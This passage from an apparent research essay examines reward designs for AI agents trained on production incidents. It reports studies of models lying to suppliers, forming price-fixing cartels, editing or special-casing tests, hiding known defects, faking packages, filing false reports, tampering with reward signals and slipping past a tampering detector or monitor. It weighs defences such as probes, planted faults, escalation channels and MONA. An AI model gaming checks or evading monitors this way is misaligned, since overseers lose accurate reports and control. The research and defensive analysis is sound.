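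Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no cases of the model using the deceptive tactics of previous Claude models, although the model still took part in some price-fixing. Honesty may not be the only reason it earned less, because it also did worse on a separate benchmark. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the older tactics. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

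These tests gave the models a goal but didn't train them on it. Like ODCV-Bench, they show that models already try behaviour that a profit reward could reinforce. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to training and reports strategic deception among bargaining agents tested and fine-tuned for financial gain.

Selection can also change agents without any explicit reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents competed in a market without knowing how it paid them. In one version of the experiment, they came to use fewer tokens and their answers became less accurate. The same could happen to a company's coding agent if the company keeps whichever version earns the most.

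### Guardrails and holdout groups

Companies that run online experiments usually answer these concerns in two ways. The first is a guardrail metric, a measurement that blocks a change if it gets noticeably worse. The shop in the checkout example could have blocked any change that increased refunds or complaints. A guardrail works only if someone has anticipated the harm, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy. The company has since promised to block releases over such behaviour even when A/B results look good.

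Guardrails can also miss small harms. If a change raises the refund rate from 2% to 2.2%, a standard significance test with 10,000 orders on each version would detect the rise only about one time in six. Smaller increases are even harder to detect, but a hundred changes that each raised refunds by 1% would together multiply them by 2.7.

A holdout group can reveal this kind of accumulation. The company keeps some randomly chosen users on the old version for months or years and compares them with everyone else. *Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes several cases in which the early result was misleading:

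- Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from one group's feed. The group was more active after a month but less active after two years.
- YouTube gave trashy or tabloid-style videos a lower ranking. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

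Such reversals seem to be unusual. Most of the experts thought short-term and long-term effects normally go in the same direction, and that published examples overstate the problem because reversals are more interesting. They saw a higher risk in changes to content quality, in pricing, and in games that push players too hard to spend money. The checkout change most resembles the last of these.

Results from 200 A/B tests at Netflix support the experts' view. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. In most of these cases, neither the prediction nor the 63-day result showed a significant effect. About one in five of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction had no significant benefit after 63 days, but none was significantly harmful.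 The comparison used the same measure at both times, so it couldn't detect harm that the measure didn't capture.

The results may also be less reassuring for an agent in training. People proposed the changes in these experiments because they expected them to improve the product, whereas training pushes an agent towards changes whose benefits the early measurement overstates. One workshop participant pointed out that people can exploit an early measurement too. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity without the usual effect on day-60 activity.

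A holdout group shows the combined effect of hundreds of changes, so its result can't serve as a reward for each one. The result is better suited to deciding whether to keep using an agent. Engineers also have to maintain the old software for the holdout group, whose users go without real improvements.

Both methods also depend on what the company chooses to measure. In the checkout example, 100 people spent $5,000 on things they didn't want, and the shop's accounts show this only as revenue. To count it as harm, the shop would have to ask customers a month later whether they were glad they had bought the product.

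## Reward designs meant to reduce the risks

Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from failures without teaching an agent to hide them or rewarding it for luck. Some change how a company measures failures or what it rewards, and others keep production results out of the reward. Nobody appears to have published a test of these designs on an agent trained on real incidents, so the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, small simulations and simple games.

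### Measurement the agent can't alter

The most direct defence against hidden failures is to have someone other than the agent look for them. A company can run outside probes, programs that act like customers. For example, a probe might place a test order every minute and check that it arrives. It can detect a lost order even if the agent's code logged no error. A separate team can own the probes and the alert rules, and let the agent read the rules but not edit them.

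Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested a similar separation on coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. But read-only tests didn't stop agents from writing programs that recognise a test's input and return the expected answer. An agent could similarly write code that recognises a probe's orders and handles them with special care, so probes have to look like ordinary customers.

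A company can also plant faults to measure the detection rate. If it plants 20 faults and 9 of them become recorded incidents, the estimated detection rate $\hat d$ is 45%. The estimated number of real incidents is then

$$\hat I=\frac{\text{recorded incidents}}{\hat d}$$

If the detection rates are accurate, this correction converts the 9, 4.5, 4.5 and 4 recorded incidents in the earlier table into 10, 5, 10 and 20 actual incidents. The agent with the worst code then gets the worst score instead of the best.

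However, one average detection rate for the whole service isn't enough. In the payment example, the rate is 95% for the loud version and 20% for the silent one, so dividing every penalty by the same average would still give the silent version the better score. The company has to plant faults in both kinds of code to estimate each rate, then give a reward of $-1/0.95\approx-1.05$ for a recorded incident in the loud version and $-1/0.20=-5$ for one in the silent version. If each version causes an incident once in 1,000 changes, both then have an expected reward of −0.001. This is inverse propensity scoring with the detection rate in place of the propensity, and it also fails when the probability is zero, because no weight can correct for a kind of incident that nobody records.

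The correction is also noisy. If incidents occur independently, with an average of $I$ in the period, and the company plants $m$ faults, the typical relative error of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{I\,d}+\frac{1-d}{m\,d}}$$

With 10 real incidents, a detection rate of 45% and 20 planted faults, the error in the estimate is about 53%, or five incidents. Planting 1,000 faults would only reduce it to 47%, because most of the noise comes from the small number of real incidents. For an agent that causes two incidents a month, the typical error in a monthly estimate would be more than two incidents.

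Planted faults are more useful for checking whether the monitoring has become weaker. Planting about 15 faults before an update and 15 after it would usually reveal a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 45%, but detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200 each time. The faults also have to resemble real ones. If the company plants mostly crashes, it may measure a detection rate of 90% when the rate for real incidents is 45%, and its estimate of the number of incidents will be half the true number. Realistic faults in a live service can harm users, so the company may have to plant them in a copy. Even a perfect count of incidents would not show which change caused each one or make latent defects appear sooner.

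### Credit for disclosure

An agent may know about a problem that no monitor has caught. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated when a test conflicted with the specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the episodes, but explained it clearly to the user in only 30%. In 34%, it knew about the conflict and did not disclose it.

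An escalation channel gives an agent an approved way to stop and report such a problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict instructions to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on simple tasks. On tasks in real repositories, stricter instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. It fell to 9% when GPT-5 could also end the attempt by flagging the task for a human. This option reduced cheating about as much for o3, another OpenAI model, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

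In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer models on nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Most of the checkers could reject valid answers. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| Measure | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

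With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated, while the other two, both Gemini models, still cheated in some cases. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Agents filed 154 reports, of which 153 named the actual defect. The reports also revealed defects that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning had missed, raising the share of runs with a detected defect from 38% to 48%. However, Gomez told the agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so this instruction may explain part of the effect attributed to the tool.

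A reporting tool can also make no difference. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain. When the only measure was Gomez's reporting tool, two models faked the package in all 32 runs. Neither model did so when the prompt forbade substitutes and filing a report ended the run. With the same measures in Repo2Run, an existing setup agent, one of these models still faked the package in 13 of 16 runs. It stopped only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which had put more emphasis on passing tests. A reward for few incidents could similarly emphasize a clean record, which might make agents less likely to use a reporting tool.

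Agents also have to recognise when they need help. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that on-call agents will make a complex outage worse with failed repairs before any human gets involved. This prediction is an opinion, but none of these experiments tested an agent during an outage.

Besides changing an agent's instructions and tools, a developer can train it to disclose problems by rewarding honesty separately from success. *Split Personality Training* (2026) briefly describes OpenAI's version of this, called confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour. A coding agent trained this way could admit that it had skipped a load test without losing any of its reward for the code change.

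In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning to teach models to admit simple factual mistakes. The models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals they had been instructed to pursue. Questioning the fine-tuned models identified these goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model.

An agent can disclose only what it knows. If an agent had written Microsoft's July update, it could have reported that the load tests ran mostly on machines with fewer cores, but it probably wouldn't have known about the defect.

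### When rewards for reports invite false ones

If a company rewards an agent for every report, the agent gains by reporting everything. If a confirmed report instead earns $b$ and a false one is penalized by $c$, the agent gains from a report whenever the probability of a real defect is above $c/(b+c)$, as with Tab's suggestions. With $b=0.2$ and $c=0.05$, the agent does best by reporting anything more than 20% likely to be a real defect. The company has to check the reports, which may take minutes for a faulty test and days for a suspected race condition.

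Rewarding an agent for reporting its own faults would also give it a reason to create them. The company can avoid this by applying a small penalty $f$ to a disclosed fault instead of rewarding the disclosure. If the fault is certain to cause an incident, the agent's expected penalty for hiding it is $d$, so disclosure is better for the agent only if $f$ is less than $d$. At a detection rate of 20%, $f$ has to be below 0.2, or below 0.02 if the fault has only a 10% chance of causing an incident. Credit for disclosure therefore works better when the company also has good independent monitoring.

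False reports were rare in the experiments with escalation channels. Only one of the 154 reports in Gomez's study was inaccurate, and Matter's agents never reported a problem when the setup was possible. But neither study rewarded agents for reporting. Reward also matters indirectly. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that training debugging models only to pass unit tests taught them to "hallucinate bugs in code that is already correct".

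Some models also make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, in 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was 0–2.5%. A developer who rewards confessions without checking them could reinforce false ones. Vague confessions are also a problem. Many of the cheating agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* mentioned their special-case code only in neutral terms such as "compatibility value".

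Competition gives agents another reason to file false reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents competing for rewards in settings where any report removed the accused agent. Models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained them to do so. In two of the three simulations, well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as badly behaved ones. Ye and Steinhardt made the system harder to abuse by tracking each agent's reliability and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. A company would create a similar incentive if it counted an incident against whichever agent a competing agent blamed.

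### Judging the decision instead of its later result

A reward based on incidents can penalise a careful change that failed through bad luck and favour a careless one that hasn't failed yet. Reviewers can instead score the decision based on what the agent could have known at the time, checking, for example, whether it read the relevant files and tested on the right machines. They can give the score within hours, and it clearly applies to that decision.

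Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed a method for agents that can alter their own scores. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, while a supervisor scores the other, $k$, and training adjusts only the probability of $k$. Let $u(k)$ be the supervisor's true score, $c_a$ the amount that carrying out $a$ adds to the reported score, and $g_k$ the direction that makes $k$ more probable. The average update is

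$$E[(u(k)+c_a)\,g_k]=E[u(k)\,g_k]+E[c_a]\,E[g_k]=E[u(k)\,g_k]$$

The middle step holds because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and the last step holds because $g_k$ averages to zero. Tampering adds noise but gives the tampering action no advantage on average.

For a coding agent, this would mean writing two versions of each change, releasing one and having reviewers score the other. If the released version inflated the scores, training would apply the inflated score to the reviewed version. The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally. It would not hold if the released code convinced reviewers that discarding errors was good practice, because that would raise scores more for versions that discard errors.

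Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its score by moving them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
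| Training on rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Decoupled approval earned about 7% less than the ideal in the bottom row. But the supervisor in this test was a network trained on the true rewards, and people reviewing code can't foresee consequences nearly as well.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cheating that takes several steps. For example, an agent could make the alerts less sensitive in one change and release risky code in the next. If the agent is rewarded for having fewer recorded incidents that month, ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce both changes. MONA rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The change that weakened the alerts then gets no reward for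 a low incident count at the end of the month.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. Ordinary training taught it to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to catch. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the nationality.

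A third experiment used a game in which the agent could score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents cheated in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. MONA's protection depends on keeping later results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, the hidden use of nationality returned. A company that trained an automatic reviewer on its incident log could partly recreate this problem.

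Replacing a perfect overseer with a trained one can also make the agent less likely to complete the intended task. In Heath's best run with a trained overseer, the agent never cheated but completed the task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so longer training might close much of the gap.

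MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as silently discarding an error. An agent still gains by making a bad change look good to its reviewer, and reviewers can't penalise a latent defect they overlook. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

### Simulated operations

In a simulated service, the company plants failures itself, so it knows the cause of each one. It can also run the same traffic with and without an agent's change. If the service fails repeatedly with the change but not without it, the change contributed to the failure. All agents can work on the same tasks, and each can make many attempts from the same starting point. The company can create the conditions that trigger a latent defect, such as a traffic peak during maintenance, instead of waiting months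 for them.

A simulator could supply many more failures than a real service. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations of a fault and a component, before adding background disturbances or combining faults. A real service with two incidents a month would take about 150 years to produce that many. One SREGym scenario sets a timeout of 50 milliseconds and allows 30 retries. Under heavy traffic, a brief processor overload makes requests time out and retry together, and the service stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. An agent trained on such cases could learn when retries are dangerous without charging real customers twice.

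Even in a simulator, the reward needs to depend on whether simulated customers can use the service and whether the fault is gone, not on whether an alert has cleared.

Scoring can also be wrong even when the exact cause is known. Clark and colleagues use a language model to compare an agent's diagnosis with the known cause, and it agreed with a human expert in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Two other models agreed with the expert in only 85 and 88 cases. Clark and colleagues also criticise benchmarks in which an agent can end the failure only by stopping the tool that creates it. Training on those benchmarks could teach an agent to look for the tool.

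The largest weakness is that the simulator differs from production. Microsoft's load tests were a simple simulation, and they missed the July defect. Randomly varying the hardware, traffic and timing would help with conditions that engineers know can change, but it can't reproduce a dependency that nobody has discovered. The simulator also goes out of date as agents and engineers change the real software, so someone has to keep updating it.

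Agents may also notice that they are in a simulation. Matter made his test repositories more realistic after an agent remarked that one looked like a test setup. Differences between the simulator and the real world do have one advantage. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent has no incentive in training to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Apparently no one has published measurements of how well an agent trained in simulated operations handles real incidents.

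### Production metrics as a veto

A company can also keep production metrics out of the reward and use them only to reject bad versions of the agent, much as companies use guardrail metrics to block harmful changes. It trains each new version on tests, simulations or reviewers' scores, then compares the new version's production metrics with the current version's on randomly assigned work.

Incidents are too rare for this veto to catch small differences. With the same formula and 1,000 changes a month from each version, the company would need about two years to detect a rise in the incident rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. It could detect a rise to 1% with about a month of changes, plus the time incidents take to appear. Tracking rollbacks and error rates would be faster, but it would miss faults that develop slowly.

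The main advantage of a veto is that the agent isn't trained against the measurement. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering, and it caught every case when the agent had not been trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's warnings. This agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor favours whatever the monitor misses.

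A veto applies much weaker pressure because it gives only one pass-or-fail result for each version of the agent and doesn't reinforce the actions that produced a clean record. But the company keeps the versions that pass, so repeated vetoes can favour versions that hide incidents.

Suppose a company develops several lines of agents, training each new version from the last and abandoning a line when a version fails the veto. In 10% of the lines, the agents hide errors, which gives each version a 90% chance of passing instead of 50%. Each veto check multiplies the odds that a surviving line hides errors by $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The probability that a surviving line hides errors rises from 10% to 17% after one check, 68% after five and 98% after ten. If engineers instead keep adjusting a failed version until it passes, their adjustments may also select for hiding errors. Planted faults and outside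 probes would reduce the advantage of hiding errors and could reverse it.

The company can also have engineers review each incident and write a new test based on it. After the double payments in the earlier example, they could write a test in which the bank replies slowly and the code must not charge anyone twice. The agent could then practise on that test thousands of times and get an immediate, repeatable score. Krentsel and colleagues propose a similar approach. If the engineers misunderstood the incident, their colleagues can read the test and correct it.

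Turning incidents into tests takes skilled work, and two incidents a month would yield only about 24 tests a year, all for failures that somebody already understands. Agents can also learn to cheat on these tests, as *ImpossibleBench* shows, so the company should keep some of them hidden from the agents.

### Which design addresses which fault

The table shows roughly how much each design reduces the problems discussed in earlier sections. "Largely" applies only if the company carries out the design well. For simulation, it also applies only to failures that the simulator can reproduce.

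| Fault | Independent measurement | Credit for disclosure | Judging decisions | Simulation | Veto and new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame falls on the wrong change or decision | No | Partly | Largely | Largely | Partly |
| Incidents arrive after the training update | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Agents do different kinds of work | No | No | Partly | Largely | Largely, with random assignment |
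| Old logs don't cover a new agent's behaviour | No | No | Largely | Largely | Largely |
| Agents gain by hiding failures | Largely | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Business metrics reward harm to users | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
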